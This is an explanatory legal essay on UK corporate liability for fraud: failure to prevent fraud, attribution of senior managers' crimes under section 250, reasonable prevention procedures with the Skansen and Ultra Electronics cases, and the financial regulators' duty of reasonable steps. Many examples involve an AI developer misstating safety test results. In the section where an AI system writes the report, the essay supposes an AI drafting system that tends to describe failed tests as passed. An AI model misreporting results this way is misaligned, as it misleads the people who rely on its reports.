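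However, she has to believe the sentence, not just trust the model. She may be convinced that the model is harmless and still realise that the bank would want to hear about the three break-ins. She then knows that the sentence might mislead, and her confidence in the model is no defence. A specific claim about a test therefore leaves less room for self-deception than a general claim that a model is safe. If a developer publishes only broad assurances instead of its scores, a prosecutor has less definite evidence to check, and the developer's staff can more easily say that they believed the assurances.

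### Several people each know a part

In another version of the crashed-test example, four people handled the result. The engineer recorded the crashes in a log but never saw the report. An analyst copied the scores into a table without reading the rest of the log. The author worked from the table and had no reason to doubt it, and a press officer put the finished report online. Together they knew enough to see that the sentence was misleading, but there is no base fraud, because section 2 requires knowledge in the person who makes the statement. Nothing in section 199 lets a prosecutor combine the engineer's knowledge with the author's words.

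The same weakness appears in the opening example, in which a product manager leaves two failed tests out of a summary. Unless the manager realised that the omission might mislead people, nobody in that chain of testers, managers and press officers committed fraud. The failure to prevent fraud offence removes the need to trace the crime to the top of the company, but it does not address the gap that may exist in a large developer between the people who run a test and the people who describe it.

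Civil claimants have faced a similar difficulty. CMS's *Quincecare and turning a blind eye* describes a claim by a company, SIB, that a bank had dishonestly assisted a fraud. SIB did not allege that any single employee of the bank had known enough to be personally liable. The Court of Appeal began with the usual first step of the dishonesty test, which is to establish the actual state of knowledge and belief.

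A prosecutor is in a better position if somebody clearly lied and the only uncertainty is who. *X Ltd, Regina v* (2013) concerned a consumer protection offence for which recklessness was enough. The appeal judges thought it didn't matter which of the company's controlling minds was at fault, as long as the evidence pointed to at least one. A court might reason similarly about a base fraud if the evidence showed that either the engineer or the author must have known the truth and deliberately misled the bank, but this would not help the prosecutor if everyone involved was honest.

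Even when the author is innocent, a colleague may be guilty. Suppose the author asks the engineer whether the test ran properly, and the engineer, who also wants the bank to sign, falsely answers yes. The engineer has made a false statement intending to bring money to the developer. Section 2 does not require the statement to be made to the person who will pay, so the lie to a colleague may itself be the base fraud.

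It would be harder to convict an engineer who read the draft, saw the mistake and kept quiet. Under section 3 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, dishonestly withholding information is fraud only if the person has a legal duty to disclose it, and an employee's moral duty to speak up is not enough.

### An AI system writes the report

In the last version, an AI system drafts the report from the test logs and a manager approves it without reading it. The system cannot commit fraud, because only a person can. The Act mentions machines only as recipients of false statements, for example when someone enters a stolen card's number into a payment terminal. The prosecutor must therefore prove that a human being had the necessary knowledge, and the obvious candidate is the manager.

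A manager who has used the system for months without trouble, and assumes that this report is accurate too, has been careless but not fraudulent. Approving the report can be fraudulent if the manager knows that the system tends to describe failed tests as passed and suspects that it has done so again. WilmerHale suggests that a manager may count as knowing that a statement might be untrue if they understood the system's limitations, recognised a real risk that the statement was misleading, and chose not to check or qualify it. A vague awareness that AI systems make mistakes is probably not enough, just as a vague awareness that tests can go wrong would not be.

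WilmerHale illustrates the risk with a listed company whose AI system drafts an announcement telling investors that a major project has turned into a profitable contract. The finance director knows that the contract is very likely to be signed but hasn't been yet, and approves the announcement anyway to raise the share price. The director assumes that the company can blame the system if anyone complains. WilmerHale considers the origin of the error largely irrelevant. This is an easier case than the unread model report because the director, like the author who knew about the crashes, already knows the fact that makes the statement false.

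AI drafting can also leave evidence. If the manager asked the system for a reassuring account of the test results, the saved instruction may help show what the manager wanted readers to believe. People may also be more willing to mislead others when AI does the drafting. WilmerHale cites behavioural research to explain why employees find it easier to approve an AI draft they know might be misleading than to order a misstatement outright.

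When an employer trains its managers in the limitations of AI, they find it harder to claim that they trusted a draft, which makes the base fraud easier for a prosecutor to prove. But the same training can help the employer show that it had reasonable procedures. At an AI developer, a prosecutor might not need the training records, since managers whose business is building these systems could hardly claim not to know that the systems produce false statements.

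## When are a company's prevention procedures reasonable?

Once the prosecutor has proved a base fraud, a large organisation can still avoid conviction by proving that its prevention procedures were reasonable or that it was reasonable to have none. This defence is in line with a principle that the Law Commission had set out. Under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, the test is what it was reasonable to expect of that organisation, in all the circumstances, when the fraud took place.

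The Act defines prevention procedures as those "designed to prevent persons associated with the body from committing fraud offences". But many companies' existing controls are designed to stop people from stealing from the company. A rule that two managers must approve every supplier payment, for example, does little to stop a salesperson from lying to a customer.

The defence covers only procedures that were in place when the fraud was committed. A company that discovers a fraud in March and retrains its staff in April can't use the new training as a defence, although the training may help persuade prosecutors to settle.

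Procedures can be reasonable and still fail to prevent a crime. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2018) mentions a debate about whether a company's anti-bribery procedures can ever be good enough if somebody paid a bribe anyway. If they could never be good enough, the defence would be useless, since a company only needs it after a crime has happened. A jury therefore has to judge the procedures as they were before the crime, which may be difficult when it has just heard in detail how somebody got round them.

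### The burden of proof

Prosecutors normally have to prove their whole case so that the jury is sure of it. Here the organisation has to prove on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, that its procedures were reasonable. If the jury can't decide whether they were, it must convict.

The main argument for reversing the burden of proof is that the company holds the evidence. It knows what training it gave, who attended, and why it decided against a particular check. Otherwise, a prosecutor would have to show that nothing done anywhere in a company of perhaps thousands of people amounted to reasonable prevention.

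The objection to making a company prove that its procedures were reasonable is that a jury may have to convict even though it thinks the company could well have behaved reasonably. This is a particular problem if, as the Law Commission argued, the offence punishes the separate fault of poor prevention, because the company then has to disprove the only fault of its own that is in question.

The fact that the company holds the evidence doesn't fully answer this objection. Parliament could have required the company to produce some evidence of its procedures, then left the prosecutor to prove that they were unreasonable. Most of the judges in *R v Lambert* (2001), which the Home Office's guidance cites on the standard of proof, favoured this milder approach for a defence in drugs law. But reversing the burden of proof is easier to justify for a company than for a person facing prison, as Lambert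 was, because the company faces only a fine, and only after the prosecutor has proved somebody's fraud to the full criminal standard.

### The fraud triangle

The Home Office advises organisations to begin with a risk assessment, and warns that a court will rarely excuse a company that never did one. Since nobody can foresee every fraud, the Home Office suggests looking for the three conditions of the "fraud triangle", which make fraud more likely.

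The first is opportunity. In the guidance's river example, the technical head can falsify pollution data much more easily if nobody checks the monitoring system's readings against another source. Companies should ask which roles have little oversight, whether vacancies have led staff to cut corners, and whether new technologies such as AI have made fraud easier.

Commissions, bonuses and deadlines can create a motive to offend, as can pressure on the whole company from a coming merger, fundraising round or permit application.

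Rationalisation is how people justify the fraud to themselves. The guidance takes a list of common excuses from an accountancy journal:

- **The bigger mission:** "someone needs to do this to save the business"
- **Responsibility:** "everyone does it", "it was a group decision", or catching it is the auditors' job
- **Consequences:** "it is not material", "I am levelling the field"
- **The victim:** "fraud is a victimless crime", "it's their duty to exercise proper due diligence"

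Most of these excuses are about a person's standards rather than the facts, so they would not make the conduct honest under the *Ivey* test. "It is not material" is different, because someone who sincerely believes an omitted problem is trivial may not realise the statement is misleading. The Home Office wants senior managers to challenge such excuses openly, before frauds that began as exceptions become normal.

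### The six principles

The Home Office organises its advice around six principles: top-level commitment, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, due diligence, communication, and monitoring and review.

Top-level commitment means that directors and senior managers reject profit from fraud, even if this means losing business or delaying a project. The guidance also recommends practical support, including a budget, named people in charge of tasks such as investigations, and cover for when they are ill or leave. The head of compliance should be able to go directly to the board or chief executive.

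To assess its risks, a company lists the kinds of people who act for it and the frauds that each could commit. It then rates each risk by likelihood and impact, before taking any new controls into account. Companies typically review their assessments every two years, but a change in the business may require an earlier review. If the assessment is out of date, a court may decide that the company's procedures were not reasonable.

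The company then writes a prevention plan proportionate to those risks and to its control over the people concerned, which is usually greater for employees than for outsourced workers. It might vet staff in sensitive posts, split a task between two people, or change a bonus scheme that rewards cutting corners. In the river example, an obvious measure is to have someone outside the technical department check the readings against separate water samples. Somebody who didn't write the plan should test it. The company can leave a risk uncovered, but it should record that decision and the name and position of the person who made it.

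Due diligence means checking the people and firms that will act for the company, and any business it plans to buy. Contracts should let the company dismiss an agent who breaks the rules. The Home Office also suggests watching for staff whose workload or targets might lead them to commit fraud. In a chain of subcontractors, a company usually controls only its relationship with the firm it hired, but it can ask that firm to impose similar terms on the next one.

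Communication covers training and whistleblowing. The guidance warns that it isn't enough for senior managers to forbid fraud if middle managers ignore them and encourage junior staff to get round the procedures. Staff need a way to report concerns that doesn't depend on the people they are worried about, and protection from retaliation if they use it.

Finally, the company should look for fraud, investigate suspicions independently and check whether its procedures work. Most large companies already look for frauds against themselves, but they may also need to look for frauds that would benefit them. The guidance suggests collecting training attendance figures and test results, though attendance figures don't measure whether the training changes anyone's behaviour.

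### The limits of the guidance

The Home Office says its guidance is not a "safe harbour", so following all six principles does not guarantee a defence. Even a company that follows the guidance strictly may lose if it never addressed an unusual risk in its business. It is also possible to depart from the guidance and still persuade a court that the company's approach was reasonable. But few companies will want to depart far from it because, according to the barristers' chambers 2BR, prosecutors consult the guidance when deciding whether to bring charges.

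Compliance with other regulations is not an automatic defence. The guidance gives the example of recycling firms, which issue official notes recording how much packaging waste they have recycled. A firm accused of failing to prevent fraud over these notes could not defend itself merely by saying it is regulated. It would need to have checked whether its existing processes could stop someone from issuing a false note, and improved them if they couldn't. If those processes already dealt with the risk, it would not need to build a second system.

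The other form of the defence, that it was reasonable to have no procedures, will seldom help a large organisation. The guidance's example is a public authority using its legal powers to resolve a crisis. Even then, the authority should introduce procedures as soon as it reasonably can.

### Skansen Interiors

No court has yet ruled on the fraud defence. The closest evidence comes from the offence of failing to prevent bribery, where a company has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate" procedures. Skansen Interiors, an office refurbishment firm with about 30 staff, was the first company to put that defence to a jury.

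In 2013 Skansen won two contracts in London worth £6 million. Its managing director had arranged to bribe a project manager at DTZ, the property company that had invited Skansen to bid. Skansen paid the project manager £10,000 in two instalments, against false invoices for surveys and drawings. A new chief executive arrived in January 2014, became suspicious and introduced the firm's first anti-bribery policy. The managing director agreed to follow it, and a few days later tried to pay the project manager another £29,000. Skansen stopped the payment, dismissed the managing director and went to the police, but prosecutors charged the company as well.

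*The Jury is Out on Compliance*, by Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson, three lawyers from the firm that defended Skansen, describes the trial. Skansen argued that a company working from one open-plan office didn't need elaborate controls, and that its staff didn't need a detailed policy to know that bribery was wrong. It had general policies on honest dealing, one of them on a laminated card on the office wall. Several people had to approve each invoice, and the contracts prohibited bribery. Skansen also pointed out that it had stopped the largest payment.

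The prosecutor replied that Skansen had few records of efforts to prevent bribery. Nobody had checked that staff had read the policies, nobody was responsible for anti-bribery work, and the firm had changed nothing when the Bribery Act came into force. *First contested UK prosecution for failing to prevent bribery leads to conviction* (Simmons & Simmons, 2018) reports that the jury convicted Skansen on 21 February 2018. By then the company was dormant and had no money, so the court imposed no punishment.

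The invoice checks were a weak defence because senior managers were involved in the bribery. When the accounts team questioned how the payments had been recorded, these managers told the team to move them to an unrelated cost code. The team had no formal way to report a concern to anyone above those managers. The stopped payment was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because it resulted from a new chief executive's suspicion, and the company had already paid the first two bribes.

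The verdict sets no legal standard, because juries don't give reasons and the judge did not explain what "adequate" means. Barry and Richard (2018), in *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot*, doubt that it offers any wider lesson, since a company without a specific anti-bribery policy could hardly expect to win. But the verdict suggests that general honesty policies and ordinary accounting checks may not satisfy a jury, even when the company is small.

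### Ultra Electronics

Ultra Electronics, a defence and aerospace group with more than 4,000 employees, had many of the documents that Skansen lacked, including written policies on agents, bids and joint ventures. But on 1 May 2026 it accepted responsibility for failing to prevent bribery in connection with an airport contract in Oman and two unsuccessful bids in Algeria. The judge approved a deferred prosecution agreement with a penalty of £10,083,150, plus £4.8 million in costs (Hilliard, 2026, *The Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings Ltd*). The company and the SFO agreed the facts, so no court tested the evidence. The SFO charged no individuals.

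According to the Serious Fraud Office's *Statement of Facts*, Ultra had no formal process for assessing bribery risks, even though it relied on agents and joint ventures in countries where corruption was common. Staff were supposed to complete an approval form for every bid. Investigators found no final form for the Oman contract and only an incomplete draft for one of the Algerian bids. Staff filled in the form for the other Algerian bid months after submitting the bid. That form stated that no agent would be involved, although Ultra had already carried out limited checks on one.

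Another control failed because Ultra didn't update a threshold. Ultra required extra checks on agents in high-risk countries, defined as those scoring 4 or less out of 10 on Transparency International's corruption index. Algeria scored 2.9 in 2011. The next year, the index switched to a 100-point scale, and Algeria scored 34. Ultra left its threshold at 4, so Algeria counted as low-risk and the agents on the Algerian bids were exempt from the extra checks.

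Ultra's company secretary asked a manager how he knew that the company's local partner in Oman had dealt ethically with the government, and the manager answered that he didn't know. The project went ahead, and staff later approved payments of about £1.3 million to one man's personal bank account. The SFO and Ultra agreed that some or all of this money was probably meant for an official.

Having a compliance programme helped Ultra very little. In deciding whether to settle or prosecute, the SFO counted the programme's existence in Ultra's favour and its ineffectiveness against it. When calculating the penalty, the SFO accepted that Ultra had made some effort to prevent bribery, but placed it in the highest category of blame. It tripled £6.79 million, its estimate of the gain at stake. It then took off 45 per cent, mainly because Ultra had reported the Algerian conduct itself and cooperated,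 and another 10 per cent because the offences overlapped. The 45 per cent discount could have been 50 per cent if Ultra had disclosed the Omani conduct earlier.

New owners bought Ultra in 2022, replaced its board, appointed a chief compliance officer and sharply reduced its use of agents. These reforms came too late to provide a defence, but they helped persuade the judge to approve the agreement.

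Ultra seems not to have noticed its mistake with the index. Courts are likely to be less forgiving when a company knew about the weakness. In an earlier bribery case against Sweett Group, a construction consultancy, the court found that the company had known for years that its systems were unfit and had chosen to ignore this, according to Mondaq's *First UK corporate conviction for failure to prevent bribery*.

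### "Adequate" and "reasonable" procedures

The Bribery Act's word, "adequate", sounds stricter than "reasonable". A prosecutor could argue that procedures that failed to stop a bribe were by definition inadequate, whereas reasonable precautions can fail. In 2019 a House of Lords committee recommended that the official bribery guidance rule out this stricter reading, as the law firm Fieldfisher reported in *House of Lords Select Committee determines Bribery Act 2010 is an exemplary piece of legislation*. The government declined to clarify the guidance, according to Ashfords' *Anti-bribery Procedures* (2019).

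The difference in wording would hardly have helped Ultra, since a risk threshold on the wrong scale is not reasonable either. Skansen might have had a slightly better chance, because it could have argued that it was unreasonable to expect a formal anti-bribery programme from 30 people in one room. But the fraud offence does not cover a firm of that size unless it belongs to a larger group. The wording is most likely to matter when a large organisation took serious precautions against a particular fraud and an employee went to great lengths to defeat them. The word "reasonable" makes it easier for the organisation to argue that the jury should judge its precautions rather than the result.

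## When does a senior manager's crime count as the company's own?

Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, an organisation commits any crime that one of its senior managers commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. If a senior manager commits fraud in this way, the company is guilty of the fraud itself, not just of failing to prevent it. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the manager was the company's directing mind and will, the requirement that was the obstacle in the Barclays case.

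### From economic crimes to all crimes

Parliament first enacted this rule in section 196 of the 2023 Act, which took effect on 26 December 2023. *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (Horder, 2025) describes the Act as Parliament's first significant change to the common-law principles of corporate criminal liability. Section 196 covered only economic crimes, such as fraud, theft, false accounting, bribery and money laundering. It also covered conspiracy to commit them, the kind of charge Barclays had faced.

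Section 250 replaced section 196 on 29 June 2026. It keeps the earlier rule almost word for word but applies it to every crime in UK law. According to *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a commentary by the London law firm Slaughter and May, the section sits near the end of a very long Act and passed through Parliament quietly and without amendment. The newly covered crimes include computer hacking, unlawfully obtaining personal data, and destroying documents relevant to a regulator's investigation, according to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

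Companies probably still can't be convicted of some crimes. The joint guidance of the Crown Prosecution Service and the SFO limits corporate liability to offences punishable with a fine, because a court can't imprison a company. The lawyer Tom McNeill wrote in *Corporate crime and the senior manager test*, while the 2026 Act was still a Bill, that courts have repeatedly held that only humans can commit crimes such as assault or dangerous driving. He still saw some risk that the new wording would cover them.

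Manslaughter is another doubtful case. Parliament abolished gross negligence manslaughter for companies in 2007, when it created the separate offence of corporate manslaughter. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) warns that a company could now be guilty of the old crime through a senior manager, but it is not obvious that section 250 brings it back.

Prosecutors can still use section 196, despite its repeal, against companies whose managers committed economic crimes while it was in force. Under section 16 of the *Interpretation Act 1978*, a repeal normally leaves existing criminal liability intact and allows new cases to be brought over it. If a finance director paid a bribe in 2025, prosecutors can use section 196 to prosecute the company in 2027. If the same director destroyed evidence in 2025, prosecutors would have to rely on the identification doctrine, because that crime was not on the 2023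 list. The doctrine is also the only way to attribute a fraud committed before 26 December 2023 to the company.

Section 196 expressly applied only to crimes committed after it came into force. Section 250 has no such wording, but the law firm Pinsent Masons (2026) reads it as covering only offences committed on or after 29 June 2026. Courts would very likely agree, since they presume that Parliament does not create criminal liability for past conduct.

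### Who is a senior manager?

A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in at least one of two activities:

- deciding how to run or organise the business, or a substantial part of it
- actually running or organising the business, or a substantial part of it

The decision-making part of the definition can include a strategist with no staff. The managing part can include someone who runs a large division under policies that other people set.

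The government's explanatory notes to the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, which used the same definition of "senior manager", say that the term would normally include directors and officers such as the chief financial officer, whether or not they sit on the board. It would also include people with significant roles in a function such as human resources, and it can include those in strategic or regulatory compliance roles. Job title, pay, qualifications and employment status don't matter, so an outside consultant who runs a major division in practice could be a senior manager. Whether a part of the business is "substantial" depends on its importance to the whole business, so a small department may qualify if the company's main activities depend on it.

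CMS points out that a person's status as a senior manager may change over time. In financial services, regulators approve named individuals for certain senior jobs, but CMS expects the facts of each case to matter more than these formal labels.

The definition of a senior manager comes from the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, under which an organisation can be guilty if gross failures in the way it manages its activities cause a death. Parliament required senior management's failings to be a substantial element of the breach, so that junior managers' failings alone would not make an organisation guilty. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter* guidance says that a regional manager could count if the region is a substantial part of the organisation's activities. It tells prosecutors to consider the organisation's size, its tiers of management, the range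 of its activities and people's job descriptions.

However, the 2007 Act uses the definition for a different purpose. According to the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes*, corporate manslaughter does not depend on the guilt of any individual. Prosecutors can add together the failings of several people even if none of them committed a crime, whereas under section 250 they must find one senior manager who committed one. Manslaughter cases may therefore help courts decide who counts as a senior manager, but they offer little help in proving that person's guilt.

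Roper, who studied the corporate manslaughter cases, argues that they are few mainly because the enforcement environment is complex, not because prosecutors must prove senior management's involvement. If that is right, the definition of senior management may be workable.

### Actual or apparent authority

Companies rarely authorise their managers to commit crimes, so it is enough that the manager had authority to do the type of act involved, or that people in that position ordinarily do it. The explanatory notes give the example of a chief financial officer who deliberately makes false statements about the company's finances. The company is liable because making statements about its finances is part of the officer's job.

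This approach would probably have changed the Barclays ruling if the rule had existed in 2008. A prosecutor could have argued that any dishonesty in the negotiations fell within the executives' authority, even though they couldn't approve the deal themselves.

In civil law, a person has apparent authority when the company has led outsiders to believe that the person may act for it. Suppose a company privately forbids its sales director to discuss safety tests, but keeps sending her to customers as its expert on the subject. She has no actual authority to make claims about the tests, but customers have good reason to think she does. O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) takes the view that the section can cover acts that break a company's internal policies. Slaughter and May cautions that criminal courts may not apply the civil rules in the same way, because the reasons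 for holding a company to a contract differ from those for convicting it.

### Four people at an AI developer

An employee at an AI developer with 1,500 staff might try to win a contract by telling a customer that a model passed a safety test, knowing that it failed. Whether the developer is itself guilty of fraud depends on who that employee is.

The chief executive is clearly a senior manager. Making claims about the company's products is an ordinary part of the job, so there would be little dispute that the chief executive was acting within their authority.

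**The head of safety research** is probably, though arguably not, a senior manager at a company where they decide which tests a model must pass before release. The department may have only 60 staff, but the company can't sell its main product until they have finished. The notes' reference to regulatory compliance roles also supports this conclusion. The argument is much weaker if the head of safety research runs a group that publishes academic papers and has no say over releases. Whether a senior manager acted within their authority is a separate question. Describing test results to a customer is probably within this role's authority, but forecasting the company's revenue for investors probably isn't.

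**The head of communications** is harder to classify. A prosecutor could compare the role to running human resources, and could argue that public trust is essential to a company that sells AI models. The defence could reply that communications staff describe the company's activities but don't manage a substantial part of them. Much would depend on what the person did. Someone who sat on the executive committee and helped decide when to release models would be easier to classify as a senior manager than someone who only edited announcements that others had approved.

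**A team leader** who manages eight testers is clearly not a senior manager at a company of this size. Their work is not a substantial part of the company's activities, and the team leader only carries out a testing policy that others have set. The answer could be different at a start-up with 15 employees, where the same team might be half the company.

An accurate job description would therefore be useful evidence, but a company can't protect itself by giving its most powerful researchers modest titles.

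### The manager must commit the whole offence

Section 250 changes whose state of mind can make the company guilty. Reed Smith notes that the prosecutor must still prove the underlying offence against the individual manager, including any intent, knowledge or recklessness it requires.

Suppose the team leader hides the failed test from the head of safety research, who then honestly assures the customer that the model passed. The head of safety research has not committed fraud, and the team leader, who may have, isn't senior enough for the crime to count as the company's. The prosecutor would have to charge the company with failure to prevent fraud instead.

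A prosecutor also cannot combine the knowledge of two senior managers. If the head of safety research knows about the failure but does not know what the chief executive is telling customers, and the chief executive speaks honestly, neither has committed fraud. Section 250 is narrower in this respect than the law on corporate manslaughter.

A senior manager can be guilty without making the false statement personally. If the head of safety research tells a junior writer to leave the failure out of a report to the customer, and both know this will mislead the customer, the head has at least encouraged or assisted the writer's fraud. That is also a crime, and the company is guilty of it too.

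Section 250 would probably have allowed a trial of Barclays, but it would not have guaranteed a conviction. A company cannot be convicted under this rule unless the jury is sure that a senior manager committed the crime.

### Attribution compared with failure to prevent

| | Senior manager's crime (section 250) | Failure to prevent fraud (section 199) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must commit the underlying crime? | A senior manager | Any associated person |
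| Which crimes count? | Potentially any | Listed frauds |
| Must the person intend to benefit the organisation or its clients? | No | Yes |
| Which organisations can be guilty? | Any size | Large organisations and their subsidiaries |
| Are reasonable procedures a defence? | No | Yes |
| What is the organisation guilty of? | The manager's crime | Failing to prevent fraud |

Section 250 matters most for small AI developers, because the failure to prevent fraud offence doesn't apply to them unless they belong to a large group. Under section 250, a start-up whose founder lies to investors about a safety test can be guilty of fraud, however few people it employs. The identification doctrine would often have produced the same result, since the founder of a small company is usually its directing mind. But section 250 is easier to satisfy than the doctrine when the person who lies is, for example,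 a research director who reports to the founder.

If prosecutors aren't sure whether a large developer's head of communications is a senior manager, they can charge the company with both fraud and failing to prevent it. The second charge doesn't depend on seniority, but the company could defeat it by proving that its fraud prevention procedures were reasonable.

The two convictions may also have different consequences. Slaughter and May suggests that exclusion from public contracts may be a particular risk for a company convicted of the main crime. A developer that sells to government departments might therefore worry more about a fraud conviction than about the fine.

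### The rogue manager

Critics object that a well-run company can be guilty because of one dishonest manager. It may have trained that manager, checked their work, forbidden the conduct and reported it as soon as anyone found out, but none of this is a defence.

Slaughter and May gives the extreme example of a senior manager who diverts the company's money into their own account. The company could in theory be guilty of a fraud against itself. Even the American rule, which covers crimes by ordinary employees, requires an intention to benefit the company. A court might avoid convicting the company by deciding that a manager who steals from it is acting outside their authority, but Travers Smith notes that this is untested.

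McNeill thinks the lack of a procedures defence matters less than it seems, because a company would have little chance of proving one when the offender was a senior manager. The Skansen verdict supports him, since the firm's managing director had arranged the bribes. McNeill objects more fundamentally that the rule makes the company answer for somebody else's crime, with no longer even a pretence of punishing it for a failing of its own.

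Supporters of the rule argue that it is fair to treat a senior manager's conduct as reflecting how the company is run. This is plausible when the manager lies to win business for the company and colleagues go along with it. It is much less plausible when a department head deceives the board as well as the customer, but section 250 treats the company as guilty in both cases.

The practical reply to these objections is that prosecutors don't have to charge every company they could convict, because they must also decide that a prosecution is in the public interest. Slaughter and May lists several circumstances that might count against prosecution, including concealment from the company, a clear internal ban on the conduct, and no intended benefit to the company. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) adds that an effective compliance programme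 will be a significant factor.

This discretion will probably keep the most absurd cases out of court, but it protects companies less than a defence would, because they must rely on a prosecutor's restraint and have no defence to put to a jury. Both law firms also expect campaigners to press prosecutors to test the limits of the rule. Parliament could have excluded the embezzlement example by requiring an intention to benefit the company or its clients, as it did for failure to prevent fraud. That requirement would have made little difference when a manager lies to customers or investors, because such lies are usually meant to bring the company money.

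### Self-reporting

Section 250 may also make some companies less willing to report their managers' crimes. Under SFO guidance, a company that promptly reports suspected crimes and cooperates fully can expect to be invited to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement unless there are exceptional circumstances, according to RPC's *Latest SFO guidance on corporate self-reporting, cooperation and DPAs*. These agreements are available mainly for economic crimes, and Parliament did not extend them to the other crimes section 250 covers.

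Suppose an AI developer discovers that its head of safety research lied to a customer about a test, then destroyed the test records to obstruct a regulator's investigation. The developer could hope to settle the fraud by agreement with prosecutors. But perverting the course of justice can't be settled that way, so prosecutors would have to either charge the developer with it or take no action. If the developer reported everything, it might give them evidence for a prosecution that it couldn't settle.

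It's unclear how often this will deter companies. An agreement is still possible if the only crime is a fraudulent safety statement. Self-reporting also weighs against prosecution, whatever the crime, and a whistleblower may expose a company that stays silent. Slaughter and May suggests that prosecutors may be more reluctant to pursue companies when their only alternative to a difficult trial is dropping the case. But the developer has to decide whether to report before it knows what prosecutors will do.

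### Conduct abroad

Section 250 applies to foreign companies as well as British ones, but the manager's conduct must be a crime under UK law. If all the conduct making up the offence took place outside the UK, the company is guilty only if it would have committed the offence by doing the same things itself.

The exception is meant for crimes that UK law covers only because of the manager's personal connection with the country. If a British citizen working for an American company pays a bribe in Brazil, UK bribery law can apply to the manager because of their citizenship. But an American company with no relevant connection to the UK would not commit a UK crime by paying the same bribe, so the company is not guilty under section 250. A company incorporated in the UK would not have this protection, because UK bribery law also applies to British companies' conduct abroad.

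The exception is unlikely to help a foreign AI developer whose managers mislead people in Britain. If its chief executive lies to investors at a meeting in London, the exception doesn't apply because some of the conduct takes place in the UK. If the chief executive instead emails the lie from California and a British bank loses money as a result, the developer could argue that all the conduct took place abroad. But if the loss in Britain is enough to make the email a crime under UK law, that would be true whether the sender was the chief executive or the company, so the exception's second condition would not be met and the company could still be guilty.

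## How does the duty of reasonable steps work in financial services?

Bank customers can lose money because a manager ran a department badly, even if nobody lied to them. Criminal law seldom applies to such a manager, but financial regulators can take action against them under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR).

Two regulators enforce the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms.

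### The 2013 Commission

Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, made up of MPs and peers, in July 2012, weeks after Barclays admitted trying to manipulate LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. *Changing banking for good*, the Commission's final report, concluded in June 2013 that top bankers had avoided blame for failures by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Committees had thus protected individual bankers, much as Barclays' board and finance committee later protected the bank in court.

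Regulators already had to approve people for senior jobs in finance, but found it hard to penalise them afterwards. In 2012 the FCA's predecessor tried to impose a £100,000 fine on John Pottage, who had run a British wealth management business for the Swiss bank UBS. It argued that he should have ordered a full review of the business's controls sooner. The Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulators' decisions, found that the regulator had not proved his conduct was unreasonable.

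The Commission proposed that banks assign their most important responsibilities to named people, that if something went wrong these people would have to prove they had acted properly, and that reckless mismanagement of a bank be made a crime. Parliament enacted versions of all three proposals in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, but later abandoned the second.

The regime began in March 2016 for banks, building societies and similar firms. Parliament extended it to insurers in December 2018 and to most other regulated financial firms a year later.

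### Named managers and written responsibilities

Regulators designate certain jobs as senior management functions, including chief executive, finance director and chief risk officer. A firm normally needs a regulator's approval before appointing someone to one of these jobs, and must first satisfy itself that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound.

With each application, the firm sends a statement of responsibilities describing the parts of the business the senior manager will be responsible for managing. Many firms must also keep a map of how all their senior managers' responsibilities fit together. If the firm later breaks a rule on handling complaints, for example, these documents should show which manager was in charge of complaints.

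In financial services, the firm and the regulator settle most questions about who is a senior manager in advance, and a manager who accepts the job knows what it covers. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, by contrast, a court decides after the crime whether someone was a senior manager. The employer of a powerful head of communications may not know until a trial whether that person counts as one.

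The "certification" part of the regime covers staff, such as investment advisers, who rank below the senior managers but could still do significant harm to the firm or its customers. The firm must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs, but it doesn't need a regulator's approval to appoint them.

Conduct rules apply to nearly everyone except support staff such as cleaners and receptionists. They must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, and must be open and cooperative with regulators. Senior managers have four further duties:

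- take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is controlled effectively
- take reasonable steps to ensure that it complies with regulatory requirements
- take reasonable steps to delegate only to suitable people, and oversee them effectively
- tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know

### What the regulator must prove

Section 66A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* defines when the FCA can take action against an individual for misconduct, and section 66B does the same for the PRA. Both sections provide three grounds. One is that the person broke a conduct rule. Another is that the person was "knowingly concerned" in a breach by the firm, which requires actual knowledge. The remaining ground, usually called the duty of responsibility, applies only to approved senior managers. The regulator must show that:

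- the firm broke a relevant regulatory requirement
- the person was an approved senior manager of the firm at the time
- the person was responsible for managing the activities in which the breach occurred
- the person did not take the steps that it was reasonable to expect of someone in that position to avoid the breach or stop it continuing

None of these requires the regulator to prove what the manager knew or intended. The regulator also has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, the civil standard, rather than beyond reasonable doubt.

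Suppose an insurer has to handle claims promptly, but a backlog grows for eight months. The head of claims receives monthly figures showing the delay and sincerely believes that her staff will catch up. Under the duty of reasonable steps, that belief helps her only if a competent head of claims could have held it after seeing the same figures. In a fraud trial, by contrast, a sincere belief can be a complete defence, however unreasonable. She could be liable under the duty even if she never read the figures, because reading them is part of her job.

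The duty does not make managers answerable for everything that goes wrong in their departments. Suppose an insurer is slow to settle claims, and its head of claims had hired temporary staff, warned the board and asked for more money, which the board refused. The regulator could penalise the insurer for the delays but would struggle to penalise her.

Because of the words "or stop it continuing", a manager who acts reasonably in approving a new claims system may still breach the duty by leaving it running after complaints begin to arrive.

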